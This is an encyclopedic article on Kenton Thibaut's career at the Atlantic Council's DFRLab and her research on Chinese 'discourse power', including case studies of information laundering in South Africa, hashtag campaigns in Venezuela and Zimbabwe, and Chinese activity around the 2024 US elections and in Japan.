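# Kenton Thibaut: career and research on Chinese technology and information strategy

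## Education, early career and posts at the Atlantic Council

Kenton Thibaut is a political scientist who studies how the Chinese state uses media, digital technology and data policy to gain influence abroad. She is senior resident China fellow at the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a research group within the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to her current DFRLab biography, *Kenton Thibaut*, she heads the lab's China research and is principal investigator for its projects on China's role in the global technology ecosystem. Some of her publications deal with propaganda and covert campaigns aimed at foreign audiences, which she explains through the idea of "discourse power", the ability to set the terms in which people discuss world affairs. Others deal with the digital infrastructure, data rules and AI that China exports or promotes abroad.

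Before turning to technology and information strategy, Thibaut worked on village politics in China and later on the politics of the party leadership. She then spent five years advising companies before she joined DFRLab.

### Education and fieldwork

Thibaut earned a graduate certificate in Chinese studies at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, which Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University run jointly. She also holds a master's degree from the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies (SAIS). DFRLab lists the subject as international economics, while ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, lists it as international economics and China studies. She has lived in mainland China and Taiwan for more than five years and is proficient in Mandarin.

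Three competitive fellowships supported her research: a Fulbright, a Blakemore Freeman Fellowship and a Boren National Security Fellowship. The Fulbright is from the US government's international exchange programme. The Blakemore Freeman Fellowship pays for the study of Asian languages in Asia, and the Blakemore Foundation's *2025 Blakemore Freeman Fellows* includes students of Chinese in Taipei, Japanese in Yokohama and Korean in Seoul. According to *Boren Awards*, a guide from DLNSEO, the US defence office for language and national security education, Boren Fellowships go to American graduate students who design their own projects combining language and culture study overseas, in areas critical to national security. Her biographies do not date the awards or connect them with a particular stay in China.

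Thibaut's early interest was in Chinese domestic politics, especially in the countryside. She described this period in *China's Overseas Influence Operations*, a podcast interview with Eleanor M. Albert that Georgetown University's Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues published on 10 May 2023. Academics at the time were excited about village elections and the prospect of grassroots democracy in China. She spent about a year doing fieldwork in rural Sichuan, a province in the southwest, where she studied protesters who used the state's language against local politicians. This gave them more bargaining power, because a local official can dismiss a complaint in a villager's own words more easily than one that quotes the government.

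Political conditions then tightened. Thibaut's interest also shifted to party and elite politics, which she called "the more top-down aspect of the state-society relationship".

### Brookings and the advisory years

She pursued that interest at the John L. Thornton China Center of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, where she worked on Chinese elite politics and leadership decision-making. An older version of DFRLab's *Kenton Thibaut* page lists her as a research assistant there.

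Thibaut then spent five years in the private sector, advising multinational firms on regulatory risk and their relations with the Chinese government. Her clients were in industries including aerospace, health, technology and consumer goods. The only employer named in her biographies for this period is GreenPoint Group, a small strategic advisory firm in Washington, where she was an associate. According to ChinaFile, she worked there in Chinese and English, analysing what Chinese policies meant for clients with a stake in commercial and foreign relations between China and the United States. She had left for DFRLab by the time the consulting group Ankura bought GreenPoint in April 2023. Ankura (2023) described the firm as an adviser to executives of leading corporations and non-profit organisations, with a team in Beijing and Washington.

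She remembers the work as fun. Helping companies navigate the Chinese bureaucracy showed her government procedures that outsiders seldom observe, or "how the sausage actually gets made", as she told the Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues. The job may also have helped her notice the change that redirected her career, because foreign companies were among its first targets.

### The turn to influence operations and open sources

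Around 2017 and 2018, Thibaut noticed that China had become much more aggressive about policing how media outlets and companies referred to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. Companies could get into trouble just for listing Taiwan separately on a website, and she recalled the hotel group Marriott and a couple of airlines as high-profile cases. The Chinese government was now correcting the wording of private firms outside its borders, which Thibaut saw as the beginning of an effort to change the stories that people abroad tell about China.

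She then saw the effort widen. Chinese officials openly pushed back against Western accusations of human rights abuses and forced labour in Xinjiang, a region in western China. They also became more active in shaping accounts of Hong Kong, especially of the protests and the national security law. Thibaut dated the Hong Kong activity to around 2018 and 2019, but Beijing did not impose the law until 2020.

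Around the time Thibaut changed subjects, China was growing more closed, and with the COVID-19 pandemic, she said, "things really shut down". The Chinese counterparts she used to talk to became very careful with their language, and even the more liberal academics among them kept to the official line, so these conversations became less and less informative. Thibaut concluded that a China analyst had to be able to succeed without relying on access.

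So she shifted towards digital forensics, statistical analysis and open-source investigation, which is research using publicly available material such as social media posts, official documents and company records. These methods suit the study of influence campaigns because a campaign aimed at foreign audiences has to appear where they can see it and leaves traces there, while a decision inside the party leadership may leave none. Other researchers can also check a finding against the same posts and records, which they cannot do with a private conversation in Beijing. However, these methods give less insight into motives. A researcher can see what an embassy posted, but cannot tell from the post who ordered it or what that person hoped to achieve.

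This is Thibaut's own account, given several years after the events, but her publications are consistent with it. An earlier version of her DFRLab author page, *Kenton Thibaut*, lists articles going back to December 2021, when China's borders were still largely closed to foreign researchers.

### DFRLab and the Democracy + Tech Initiative

Open-source investigation was already DFRLab's speciality. The Atlantic Council set up the lab in 2016. According to DFRLab's *Who we are*, its task was to analyse disinformation about Russia's invasion of eastern Ukraine and use open-source methods to prove the Russian presence there. *Distract, Deceive, Destroy*, an early report on Russia's air war in Syria, appears in the Atlantic Council's *Digital Forensic Research Lab*. Published in April 2016, it used open-source data to link Russia to attacks on civilian facilities.

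The lab has since grown to more than 30 experts and staff on five continents. DFRLab divides its work into three areas. Its researchers investigate disinformation, online harms, foreign interference and the policies of online platforms. They set research standards and train people in other countries to carry out similar investigations there. They also use this work to write policy recommendations, and they collaborate with governments, media, technology companies and civil society. DFRLab's stated mission also includes political aims, such as exposing disinformation and protecting democratic institutions from those who would undermine them online.

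Thibaut leads China programming for the Democracy + Tech Initiative, which concentrates on policy. DFRLab's *Democracy and Tech* describes the subject as how people fund, build and govern the technology that connects and informs the public, and how those choices affect democratic societies that respect rights. The lab launched the Initiative in June 2021 under Rose Jackson. In DFRLab's *Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab Launches Democracy + Tech Initiative* (2021), Graham Brookie, then the lab's director, praised Jackson's experience in driving policy, building technology and working with activists, and said she would connect "siloed yet interdependent communities". By September 2024, according to DFRLab's *Atlantic Council names Mark Scott as senior resident fellow* (2024), both the lab and the Initiative belonged to a larger division, the Atlantic Council Technology Programs.

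Thibaut's position spans the two, which helps explain the mix of work she publishes. In January 2026, for example, she published an investigation of Chinese online messaging about Venezuela and, with Jochai Ben-Avie, an assessment of new powers for the DFC, the US government's development finance agency.

### Titles, teaching and affiliations

DFRLab's biographies do not include the date Thibaut joined. It published her article on Chinese COVID-19 messaging in South Africa in December 2021, and another she wrote with Daniel Suárez Pérez on pro-China messaging on Venezuelan Twitter in January 2022. A ChinaFile biography last updated on 1 March 2022 lists her as "Resident China Fellow". She had probably joined by the end of 2021, unless she wrote the December article as an outside contributor.

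Thibaut's DFRLab author page lists two longer reports from 2022, her first full year. The August report covers China's ambitions in the digital domain, and the April report covers its activities in the Global South, the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. The Global South has remained a centre of her research. In the 2023 interview, Albert asked whether China's methods vary from place to place, perhaps depending on whether a country has joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure investment and lending abroad. Thibaut answered that there are definitely regional differences, and that she could say more about the Global South because so much of her research was there.

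Thibaut was later promoted to senior resident fellow, but the date is less clear. Albert still introduced her as "resident China fellow" in May 2023. *Kenton Thibaut*, an undated contributor's note from the national security publication Lawfare, gives her the senior title and describes her as a PhD candidate, so she was promoted before she received her doctorate. For a while DFRLab used both titles, with the heading "Resident Fellow, China" above text that called her a senior resident fellow. The senior title was definitely in use on 1 December 2026, when Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) listed her among the speakers for the 7 December launch of a DFRLab report on China's global influence, though she had plainly held it for some time by then.

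She has a second post at the Atlantic Council, as a senior fellow in the Indo-Pacific Security Initiative of its Scowcroft Center for Strategy and Security. Neither the 2022 ChinaFile biography nor the older DFRLab biographies mention this post. It first appears in a later version of her DFRLab biography, *Kenton Thibaut*, which predates her doctorate.

Thibaut has been an adjunct professor in Georgetown University's Security Studies Program, where she co-taught a graduate course on global information operations. This teaching appears in DFRLab's older biographies of her but not in the current one, so she may no longer teach there.

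In 2021 Thibaut became a security fellow at the Truman National Security Project, a membership body of more than 2,500 veterans, frontline civilians, policy experts and political professionals who support American leadership abroad. She is also a term member of the Council on Foreign Relations, a fixed-period membership for younger professionals. In 2022 she took part in three of ChinaFile's written discussions among China specialists, which covered Beijing's calculations over the Russian invasion of Ukraine, the lockdown of Shanghai, and the protests that spread across Chinese cities that November.

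### The doctorate

Thibaut did most of this work while she was a doctoral student at Georgetown. DFRLab still described her as a PhD candidate in the biography accompanying a November 2024 article. The current biography, which accompanies work from February 2026, lists a completed PhD in political science but does not give the year. She most likely received the degree between late 2024 and 2026, though institutional biographies often lag behind events.

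The topic of her doctoral research changed. In March 2022, ChinaFile described it as China's role in the global information environment and the implications for democratic resilience. Albert's introduction in May 2023 replaced the implications for democratic resilience with "authoritarian learning and resilience". Later biographies describe a comparison of policies on cross-border data, and the finished research examined why countries regulate such data so differently.

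Her work at DFRLab has moved in the same direction. In 2022, ChinaFile described her research as the study of Chinese digital influence operations. The lab now emphasizes how states govern data, including rules that require companies to keep data inside a country and restrictions on sending it abroad. She compares China's policies with those of the United States and the European Union, and studies how they affect control over information, technology diplomacy and the development of AI.

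## Her account of China's "discourse power"

Most of Thibaut's writing on Chinese influence rests on the idea of discourse power (*huayuquan*). She developed it in three reports that DFRLab presents as a single three-year project. The August 2022 report covers Chinese strategy, the August 2023 report looks at how the strategy works in practice, and the July 2024 report advises the US government on a response.

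### The power to speak and the power to be heard

In the Chinese view, a country has discourse power when it can shape the international order to reflect its interests and values. In *Chinese Discourse Power*, Thibaut (2022) defines it as a "narrative agenda-setting ability" to reshape global governance, values and norms so that they legitimise a state's power and make it easier to use.

Discourse power combines the power to speak, which is the ability to set out a coherent vision of the world order and spread it, with the power to be heard, which is the ability to win acceptance for that vision abroad. Acceptance in this sense requires the state's values to become part of how other states deal with one another, through norms (shared expectations about proper behaviour), formal rules and technical standards.

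Chinese officials, for example, define human rights as the right of every country to follow a development path suited to its own conditions, while the Western definition emphasises individual liberties. A diplomat who promotes the Chinese definition uses the power to speak, and China gains the power to be heard when the idea enters texts that other governments negotiate. Thibaut's *Effective US government strategies to address China's information influence* (2024) reported that "development as the basic human right" appeared frequently in a draft of the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement on digital governance.

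### Why Chinese leaders want it

According to Thibaut, Chinese leaders attribute much of American dominance to Washington's success in persuading other countries that liberal democracy and free markets are universal values. International institutions such as the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund reinforce those values, often by tying their support to reforms that encourage open markets and democratic governance. China sees itself as a "rule taker" in this system.

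Chinese scholars draw part of this argument from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who linked power to the production of knowledge. In their version, a state that decides what counts as right and wrong can train other states to behave accordingly. They also borrow from Mao Zedong, and the party's phrase "public opinion struggle" echoes his "class struggle".

By this reasoning, treating liberal democracy as the universal standard also threatens the party's survival, because one-party rule automatically fails that standard. Document No. 9, an internal party text from April 2013 that later leaked, described the promotion of universal values as a threat to the party's legitimacy. Party leaders therefore see Western criticism as a danger to their rule and conclude that China must build its own norms and find foreign support for them.

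Thibaut dates the change in policy to 2008. For three decades China had followed Deng Xiaoping's approach of hiding its capabilities and biding its time, and had put up with a US-led order while its economy grew. After the financial crisis, China's economy grew by 8.7 per cent in 2009 and 10.4 per cent in 2010 while Western countries struggled, and its leaders gained confidence in their own model. Young nationalists were also pressing the government to answer perceived insults, such as Western coverage of Tibetan independence protests around the Beijing Olympics. Official language changed quickly. Thibaut cites a count by the China specialist Michael Swaine, which found that articles mentioning China's "core interests" in foreign policy rose from one in 2001 to 260 in 2009.

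Xi Jinping gave the idea more prominence after he became party leader in 2012. In a popular account of modern Chinese history, Mao overcame foreign aggression, Deng overcame poverty, and Xi is left to overcome foreign criticism.

Much of the evidence for this reasoning comes from Chinese academic articles. Thibaut argues that they matter because party and state bodies often request such research and use it to make policy. One 2022 paper on discourse power, by a professor at the Central Party School, had funding from a foundation under the United Front Work Department, the party body that cultivates influential people outside the party. Articles like this are good evidence of the ideas the party wants to develop, but weaker evidence of what its leaders privately believe, because scholars who depend on official funding have a reason to repeat official slogans.

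### How the party reorganised around it

Xi has moved control of policy from government ministries to the party's Central Committee, most visibly in a large reorganisation in 2018. Thibaut argues that this was partly meant to build discourse power, and she groups the main bodies by which half of the concept they serve.

On the speaking side, the Central Propaganda Department sets the ideological line and instructs state media. The Cyberspace Affairs Commission writes the rules for online propaganda, and the Foreign Affairs Commission has taken over much of the direction of diplomacy from the foreign ministry. The military has its own department to promote a good image of the armed forces and the party.

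The United Front Work Department turns party guidance into propaganda strategies and recruits foreign politicians, scholars and businesspeople who can argue for Chinese policies in their own countries. Thibaut cites an estimate that united front organisations spent more than $2.6 billion in 2019, which exceeded the foreign ministry's funding. Another party body, the International Liaison Department, claims relations with more than 600 political parties and organisations in over 160 countries. Universities, companies and state media have similar duties.

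The 2018 reform strengthened party control over almost everything, so it would probably have happened without any interest in discourse power. Thibaut allows for this by saying that the party restructured the state "in part" to increase its discourse power. She also acknowledges that Chinese policy often results from bargaining between ministries, provinces and state-owned companies. In 2022 she concluded that China still had a discourse power deficit compared with the West, and that its discourse power was as much aspirational as real.

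### Public diplomacy and "exporting authoritarianism"

Governments have long used broadcasts, cultural events and exchanges to improve their image with the public in other countries, a practice known as public diplomacy. China does this too, and Thibaut said in an interview, The China Project's *Xi's push for discourse power*, that spreading positive stories about China is not inherently bad. But she objects to Chinese pressure on foreign officials to censor negative stories in their local media.

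Discourse power is a wider aim than public diplomacy because it includes internet rules, technical standards and the networks that carry information. A country could gain discourse power while remaining unpopular if enough governments adopted its rules.

Thibaut also rejects the common claim that China is exporting authoritarianism. To her, the phrase suggests a kind of "authoritarian evangelism", an effort to change how other countries govern themselves. She thinks Chinese leaders mainly want those countries to accept China as a responsible world power. She also objects that the phrase downplays the agency of the countries involved, which often buy Chinese technology because it is affordable and solves a problem.

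In the 2022 study, Thibaut also argues that Beijing has little reason to care why a government supports state control of the internet, because it gains an ally whatever the motive. One government may want more say over its digital economy, and another may want to silence critics.

Her argument is about China's aims, and she accepts that the effects can be authoritarian. She told The China Project that Chinese technology can help governments crush their opponents, and that its marketing in highly authoritarian Zimbabwe emphasises control of civil society. Her 2023 study makes it harder to separate aims from effects, because it describes China advising foreign governments on their internet laws, which changes how a country governs itself even when its government asked for the help. Thibaut's argument is strong if "exporting authoritarianism" means imposing a whole political system, but weaker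 if it includes passing on methods of control.

### Media convergence in practice

In a second study with the main title *Chinese Discourse Power*, Thibaut (2023) compares these ambitions with results. Her framework is "media convergence", China's policy of combining domestic and foreign propaganda, its online and offline channels, and their oversight. She divides the policy into channels, content and governance, and takes many of her examples from sub-Saharan Africa.

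China has reportedly spent around $1.5 billion a year since 2008 on expanding its media presence abroad, a figure Thibaut considers conservative. The state news agency Xinhua, a major beneficiary, has more foreign correspondents than any other news agency. By January 2021 it was distributing about 7,300 items a day in 15 languages and had over 200 million overseas followers on social media. Its correspondents also collect information on local politics and prominent people, some of which goes to party leaders in confidential memos.

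In March 2023 the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN had 119 million followers on Facebook, twice as many as BBC News, but on Twitter it had 13.1 million, compared with 39.5 million for the BBC's world news account. Thibaut warns that many followers could be fake, and individual posts get little response. In a sample of 800 posts by Chinese state media on the two platforms, the average post received 1,026 likes, 71 shares and 21 comments. China's official messages are also not always consistent. For example, the Central Propaganda Department and the combative diplomat Zhao Lijian at first contradicted each other on the origins of COVID-19.

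The second part of media convergence is content, which Chinese officials want to tailor to each audience. This requires data on foreign opinion. Thibaut's example of a supplier is Nebula, a Chinese data firm that signed a contract in 2016 with CCTV+, part of the state broadcaster. Nebula collects foreign reactions to news about China, analyses their meaning and groups similar ones together. It then compares public opinion with what the media organisation expected. Thibaut writes that the state could use the results for something as banal as a tourism campaign, or to help the military aim psychological warfare at Taiwan. She raises the military use as a possibility, and her description of the technology comes from the company's own announcement, so the example is better evidence of what Chinese agencies want than of what they can do.

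Other methods hide the source of content. State outlets buy space in foreign newspapers for articles that look like ordinary news, and offer local media free or cheap material through content-sharing agreements.

The third part, governance, concerns the rules and technical standards behind communication networks. Thibaut describes a strategy of "flooding the zone" at the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets many of these standards, in which Chinese members from government, business and universities vote as a bloc for Chinese proposals. Her 2022 study had mistakenly described the union as open only to government representatives. The standards matter commercially because World Trade Organization rules protect compliant products from trade bans.

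Chinese diplomats also promote "cyber sovereignty", the principle that each state has the right to control the internet within its borders. In 2015, Xi presented it as a vision for global digital governance at China's World Internet Conference. It would leave decisions about the internet to governments, whereas the United States and its allies prefer a "multistakeholder" system in which companies, engineers and civil society groups also take part.

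Thibaut gives an example of how such a norm spreads. Members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional bloc that includes China, submitted a code of conduct based on cyber sovereignty to the UN in 2011 and 2015. In 2017 China cited those submissions as precedents for its own proposal. Equipment sales strengthen the effect, since a country that buys Chinese networks along with Chinese standards and legal advice may find it hard to switch.

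### Do the messages persuade anyone?

Most of the audience research that Thibaut reviews is discouraging for Beijing. In French-speaking Africa, local outlets reproduced Russian content seven times more often than Chinese content, and those that used Chinese material did so largely because it was free. A 2016 study in Kenya found that Chinese media had little public recognition or influence compared with Western media. A Chinese state-funded survey of five Latin American countries in 2019 found that people turned to Chinese media last for news about relations with China, after domestic, regional and Western outlets.

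An experiment by Daniel Mattingly and colleagues, whom Thibaut identifies as Yale researchers, had a very different result. They surveyed people in 19 countries that varied in wealth, political system and opinion of China's leadership, and showed them a representative selection of real Chinese propaganda. The material raised the share who considered China's system superior to the American one from 16 to 54 per cent. Opinion still moved towards China when the propaganda competed directly with messages from the US government. The gains were especially large in Latin America and Africa.

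These findings are compatible because researchers showed the propaganda to participants in the experiment, while ordinary audiences have to come across it and choose to pay attention. The message that China's system delivers growth and stability may persuade those who hear it but still have little effect because few people hear it.

*Assessing PRC Media Framing and Narratives in Arabic-Language Media Environments* (Klekere, Bērziņa-Čerenkova and Cheng, 2026), a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, examines whether local media pass on Chinese messages. The researchers used keywords and machine learning to identify recurring "frames", the central ideas that organise a story, in 13,750 Arabic-language articles published by one Chinese state news site between December 2022 and June 2025. They then searched for the same frames in China coverage by eight popular outlets: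 two with audiences across the Arab world, three Egyptian and three Moroccan.

The Chinese site published more than twice as many articles about China as the other eight outlets combined. The two pan-Arab outlets had quite different priorities. The table shows the percentage of each outlet's China-related articles that contained each frame, and one article could contain several.

| Frame | Chinese state site | Al Jazeera | Asharq Al-Awsat |
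|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Infrastructure and the Belt and Road Initiative | 26.3 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| Competition with the West | 7.4 | 56.2 | 50.5 |
| Security and military rivalry | 7.7 | 30.7 | 25.8 |
| Mediation in the Palestine conflict | 1.5 | 7.6 | 6.5 |
| "Shared destiny" and Chinese global initiatives | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Klekere and colleagues judged that Chinese media were effective at presenting China as a development partner and partly effective at challenging Western influence. Chinese media also promoted China as a leader in global governance, but this message had limited uptake.

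The data do not fully support the positive verdicts. Al Jazeera would report on rivalry between China and the United States without Beijing's influence, and a shared frame does not show that one outlet took it from another. When the Chinese site increased its coverage of a topic, the others rarely did the same, with security the main exception. The study also did not measure what readers thought. Its negative finding is better supported, because the official slogans hardly appear outside Chinese media. This is a problem for China's pursuit of discourse power, since phrases such as "a community with a shared future for mankind" are supposed to express its vision of world order.

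### Elite capture

In the 2023 study, Thibaut argues that in some countries Beijing cares much less about public opinion than about elite capture, which means winning influence over a small group of decision-makers. If a few politicians control the media, the telecommunications contracts and the country's vote at the UN, China can get what it wants from them even if the public is indifferent. Opinion polls would then miss much of China's influence, which may explain weak results of this kind. She finds that China makes more progress where civic freedoms are already limited and a small political elite matters more than public support, with Zimbabwe as a rather extreme case.

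She calls this evidence anecdotal, and the caution is justified. Governments that restrict their own media may welcome Chinese technology and support Chinese positions for their own reasons, so a close relationship does not prove that China captured anyone. The argument could also become impossible to refute if good polling is counted as success and bad polling is dismissed on the grounds that the public was never the target. A fair test would have to look at what elites do. For example, researchers could check whether a government's votes, contracts or media laws changed after Chinese officials began to court it, and whether similar governments that were not courted changed less.

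### Her advice to the US government

In the final report, published on 30 July 2024, Thibaut starts from the premise that if much of China's influence works through elites, standards and infrastructure, answering its propaganda with American messaging will achieve little. Drawing on interviews, workshops and a roundtable with experts, she concludes that US policymakers focus too much on the threat of information manipulation and too little on building an open and secure information environment.

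She cites the example of Spamouflage, a large network of fake accounts linked to China. Several US agencies shared the work of identifying, attributing and disrupting such operations, yet this network had reached very few people. The government was countering online campaigns without a good sense of which ones mattered.

Her main recommendation is a national information strategy that connects technology policy, regulation and diplomacy. She does not want Washington to copy the Chinese system. American law deliberately keeps agencies that deal with foreign threats out of domestic debate, and she would keep those barriers but remove others that only hinder cooperation.

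Her detailed proposals fall into six groups: strategy, legislation, disclosure, information sharing, resources, and work with groups outside government. She wants Congress to require online platforms to publish quarterly reports on covert activity by foreign states, tell the government when such states target them, and give independent researchers better access to data. She wants intelligence agencies to declassify evidence quickly when a false story is spreading, as they did before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. She also proposes extending the agencies' cooperation on election threats to foreign influence in general, and creating joint budgets so that well-funded departments such as Defense can support poorer ones.

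For policy abroad, Thibaut recommends investing in internet access, defending the multistakeholder system at the UN, and paying for more scholarships and exchanges. She also favours supporting local civil society groups, with an emphasis on transparency and resilience because many would be reluctant to join a contest between the United States and China. Some of these measures would be as hard to evaluate as the programmes she criticises. She admits that the effects of exchanges are difficult to measure, but argues that exchanges could cost relatively little.

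## Investigations of Chinese influence campaigns

Discourse power explains why China would want to shape foreign opinion. Thibaut studies how it tries to do so by following particular messages from Chinese officials and state media into foreign news sites and social networks. *China's Discourse Power Operations in the Global South* (2022) applies this method to sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. Thibaut was the lead author and researcher, and Simin Kargar and Daniel Suárez Pérez contributed research and writing.

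The team began with Chinese policy documents, speeches, scholarship and state media to work out which messages Beijing wanted to spread in each region. They then studied how Beijing spread them, grouping the methods under two phrases from Chinese writing on propaganda. "Using international friends" means having foreigners voice Chinese positions, and "borrowing a boat out to sea" means carrying those positions on foreign platforms. Finally, they chose one country in each region and compared the output of Chinese state accounts with that of local media and officials. Thibaut investigated South Africa, she and Suárez Pérez investigated Venezuela, and Kargar investigated Iran.

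Knowing Beijing's messages in advance makes them easier to recognise abroad. But a researcher who starts from a list of those messages will also find them among people who reached the same opinions on their own.

According to the report, China concentrated on expanding its media presence in Africa, winning support over Taiwan and Xinjiang in Latin America, and discrediting Western ideas of democracy in the Middle East. As a sign of success, the report cites a study of 54 African countries between 2001 and 2018, which found that those with growing Chinese investment voted with China more often at the UN. That study measured investment, so it is poor evidence for the effect of propaganda.

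### Information laundering in South Africa

Thibaut uses the term "information laundering" for passing a state message through foreign outlets so that it appears to come from independent sources. Her main example, which she first published in DFRLab's *China's COVID-19 messaging makes its way to South Africa* (2021), is about the origin of the pandemic.

Chinese state entities own 20 per cent of Independent Online (IOL), the second-largest media group in South Africa. In 2018 the journalist Azad Essa lost his column with IOL after he criticised the persecution of Uyghurs in China. Xinhua also supplies free articles to South African outlets through a syndication agreement.

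In March 2021 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a report on possible origins of COVID-19, and the United States and 13 other countries complained that the investigators had lacked access to complete data. Chinese officials accused the United States of politicising the question and revived a baseless theory that the virus came from Fort Detrick, a US military base in Maryland whose laboratory had temporarily shut in 2019 over problems with hazardous waste.

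On 3 September 2021, IOL's foreign editor, Shannon Ebrahim, published an opinion piece calling for an investigation of American laboratories. Thibaut compared it with a Chinese foreign ministry statement from late August. Both mentioned two informal papers that China had submitted to the WHO, the "serious" safety incident at Fort Detrick, and a later outbreak of disease with symptoms similar to those of COVID-19. The piece also made some of the same arguments as a column by the Chinese consul general in Cape Town, but in different words. In her 2023 interview, Thibaut said the source was the Chinese embassy in South Africa, but the piece most closely matches the ministry's statement.

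Chinese outlets then cited the article as outside support. The consulate promoted it on the day it appeared. A week later, the party newspaper People's Daily reported the call for an investigation, attributing one editor's opinion to "S. African media" in its headline.

In the last step, the message returns to South Africa, for which Thibaut cites two other texts as evidence. In July 2021 the governing African National Congress issued a statement against politicising the search for the virus's origin, without mentioning China or the United States. Xinhua reported the statement, added accusations that Washington had intimidated WHO experts, and supplied its report to IOL, which published it. Xinhua also produced its own version of the argument in an IOL opinion piece by Anwar Adams, a Cape Town councillor. That version reached Opera News, a Chinese-owned news aggregator with around 150 million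 readers in Africa, where it appeared under the name of a third website. A reader could easily have mistaken these for several independent sources.

The Chinese part of this chain is well documented because the shareholding, the syndication agreement and the official statements are public. The evidence does not show that anyone in Beijing commissioned the South African articles. Ebrahim and Adams already had a record of pro-China opinions, and Ebrahim could have borrowed from the ministry on her own initiative. Laundering would still work if she had, since Chinese media only need a foreign author to quote.

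The effect on audiences is much less certain. Thibaut found that South African Twitter accounts mentioned the politicisation of COVID-19 about 91 per cent more often over the six months to September 2021, with peaks around China's diplomatic pushes. But the WHO inquiry was in the news worldwide, and she did not compare South Africa with countries where China had no media investments. She also cited academic research showing that South African journalists seldom relied on Chinese sources. In 2023 she was less cautious, telling the Initiative for U.S.-China Dialogue on Global Issues that Chinese talking points "really took over" IOL's pandemic coverage and crowded out local reporting. The case study does not measure what share of that coverage consisted of Chinese talking points.

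### Hashtag campaigns in Venezuela and Zimbabwe

The Venezuelan case in the April 2022 report began with a delivery of 500,000 doses of Chinese vaccine on 1 March 2021. Supporters of President Nicolás Maduro praised China on Twitter and blamed US sanctions for delaying vaccination. Early the next morning, his communications ministry made #VacunaEsperanzaYVida ("vaccine, hope and life") its official hashtag of the day, and accounts used it 15,565 times within an hour. Thibaut and colleagues calculated that retweets and quote tweets made up 93 per cent of those posts; a share above 85 per cent suggests manipulation. The 20 most active accounts each posted the hashtag 94 to 288 times, and Twitter later suspended at least 13 of them.

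The evidence suggests that the Venezuelan government ran the campaign. It pays citizens to promote its hashtags, sending the money to a smart card that the Chinese company ZTE helped set up. China received favourable publicity from the campaign, but nothing in the data suggests that it ran the accounts. The hashtag was Venezuela's top trending topic for two days, though this may reflect the payments more than public opinion.

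In Zimbabwe, by contrast, the Chinese embassy campaigned under its own name. Local activists and journalists had criticised Chinese companies for polluting and mistreating people. The Herald, a state-controlled newspaper, claimed the United States was paying reporters $1,000 for each story idea that made China look bad. The embassy promoted the accusation on Twitter with the hashtag #Mr1K, as Thibaut described in DFRLab's *China spearheads social media campaign to attack civil society in Zimbabwe* (2022).

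Use of the hashtag peaked on 6 May 2022, when a coalition of more than 70 civil society groups published a letter against Chinese business practices. That day the embassy singled out Hopewell Chin'ono, an investigative journalist, and Linda Masarira, an opposition politician, in a tweet. It received 185 retweets and 393 likes, more engagement than any other tweet with the hashtag. Accounts supporting the ruling party, ZANU-PF, repeated the embassy's attacks.

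Other sources confirm the embassy's behaviour. The China Global South Project's *Chinese Embassy in Zimbabwe Can’t Stop Talking About the “Malicious Activities”* (2022) covered the #Mr1K posts during the campaign. Two months later, Mavhunga (2022), in *Chinese Embassy in Zimbabwe Accused of Bullying Media*, reported that a media alliance had condemned the embassy for threatening "strong countermeasures" against The Standard, a newspaper that had written about violations by Chinese mining companies.

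Over a year the hashtag gained 5.91 million impressions and reached 2.62 million Twitter users. These numbers measure exposure and cover all posts with the hashtag, whether or not the poster agreed with it. Thibaut was more concerned about the campaign's political effect, arguing that it gave ZANU-PF cover to arrest critics as foreign agents. In 2023 she also linked it to a harsh law on online speech. The government had its own reasons for the arrests and the law, and it had arrested Chin'ono several times before the period she measured.

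*Joint authoritarian image management*, an academic study of Chinese investment in Zimbabwe, supports a more limited version of her argument. Zimbabwean state media at first acknowledged problems with the investments, then began to portray critics as tools of a Western smear campaign. Chinese diplomats and businesses reinforced that story and spread it abroad, which helped both sides without either needing to direct the other.

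### The 2024 US elections

Thibaut relied more on other organisations' findings in her later investigations. She published *Trends in China's US election interference illustrate its longer game* at DFRLab the day before the 2024 US election, drawing on disclosures by US intelligence agencies, technology companies and researchers.

The agencies had concluded that China, unlike Russia and Iran, did not seem to favour a presidential candidate. Thibaut thought this was because Beijing saw both candidates as hostile. Accounts linked to the Chinese state instead attacked members of Congress who had criticised the Communist Party, including Representatives Barry Moore and Michael McCaul and Senators Marsha Blackburn and Marco Rubio. The accounts accused McCaul, who supported arms sales to Taiwan, of insider trading.

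Thibaut described this as a focus on races below the presidency. But Rubio was not up for re-election in 2024, so China may have cared more about punishing its critics than about winning particular seats. That would fit her argument that the aim was to erode trust in democracy over many years, and that the campaigns would continue after the election.

She also saw tactics change. Fake accounts that had once praised China increasingly posed as Americans. Microsoft found accounts in the Spamouflage network asking for comments on border policy and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Chinese operators also used AI to write headlines and rephrase plagiarised articles, and the state brought in marketing firms and influencers. The security company Mandiant found that a Chinese public relations firm had helped finance two protests in the United States through a freelance hiring website.

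The attribution to China came mainly from intelligence agencies and companies with access to private data, so outside researchers cannot fully check it. There is even less evidence of influence on voters. One account posing as a Trump supporter reposted a false Russian story about Ukraine, which received hundreds of thousands of views after the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones shared it. A fake account can therefore occasionally reach a large audience, but Jones's followers probably made up much of this one, and nobody measured whether the story changed any votes.

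### Japan

In March 2025 Thibaut and Dylan Plung, a Japan specialist at the National Bureau of Asian Research, published the DFRLab paper *Japan’s technology paradox*. Most of their examples came from technology companies and Japanese newspapers. Meta had found a Chinese network posting claims in Japanese, including that Pfizer had manufactured a coronavirus variant. Nikkei had identified nearly 200 fake pro-China accounts on X promoting videos that supported independence for Okinawa, where many residents resent the US military bases. The videos received notable engagement, but were mostly in Chinese and seemed aimed at Chinese speakers.

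DFRLab also analyzed reposts on X between May 2023 and July 2024 and found that Japanese-speaking pro-China, pro-Russia and conspiracy communities amplified one another's posts. This helps explain how a Chinese message could spread in Japan, but it does not establish that the Chinese state directed any of these users.

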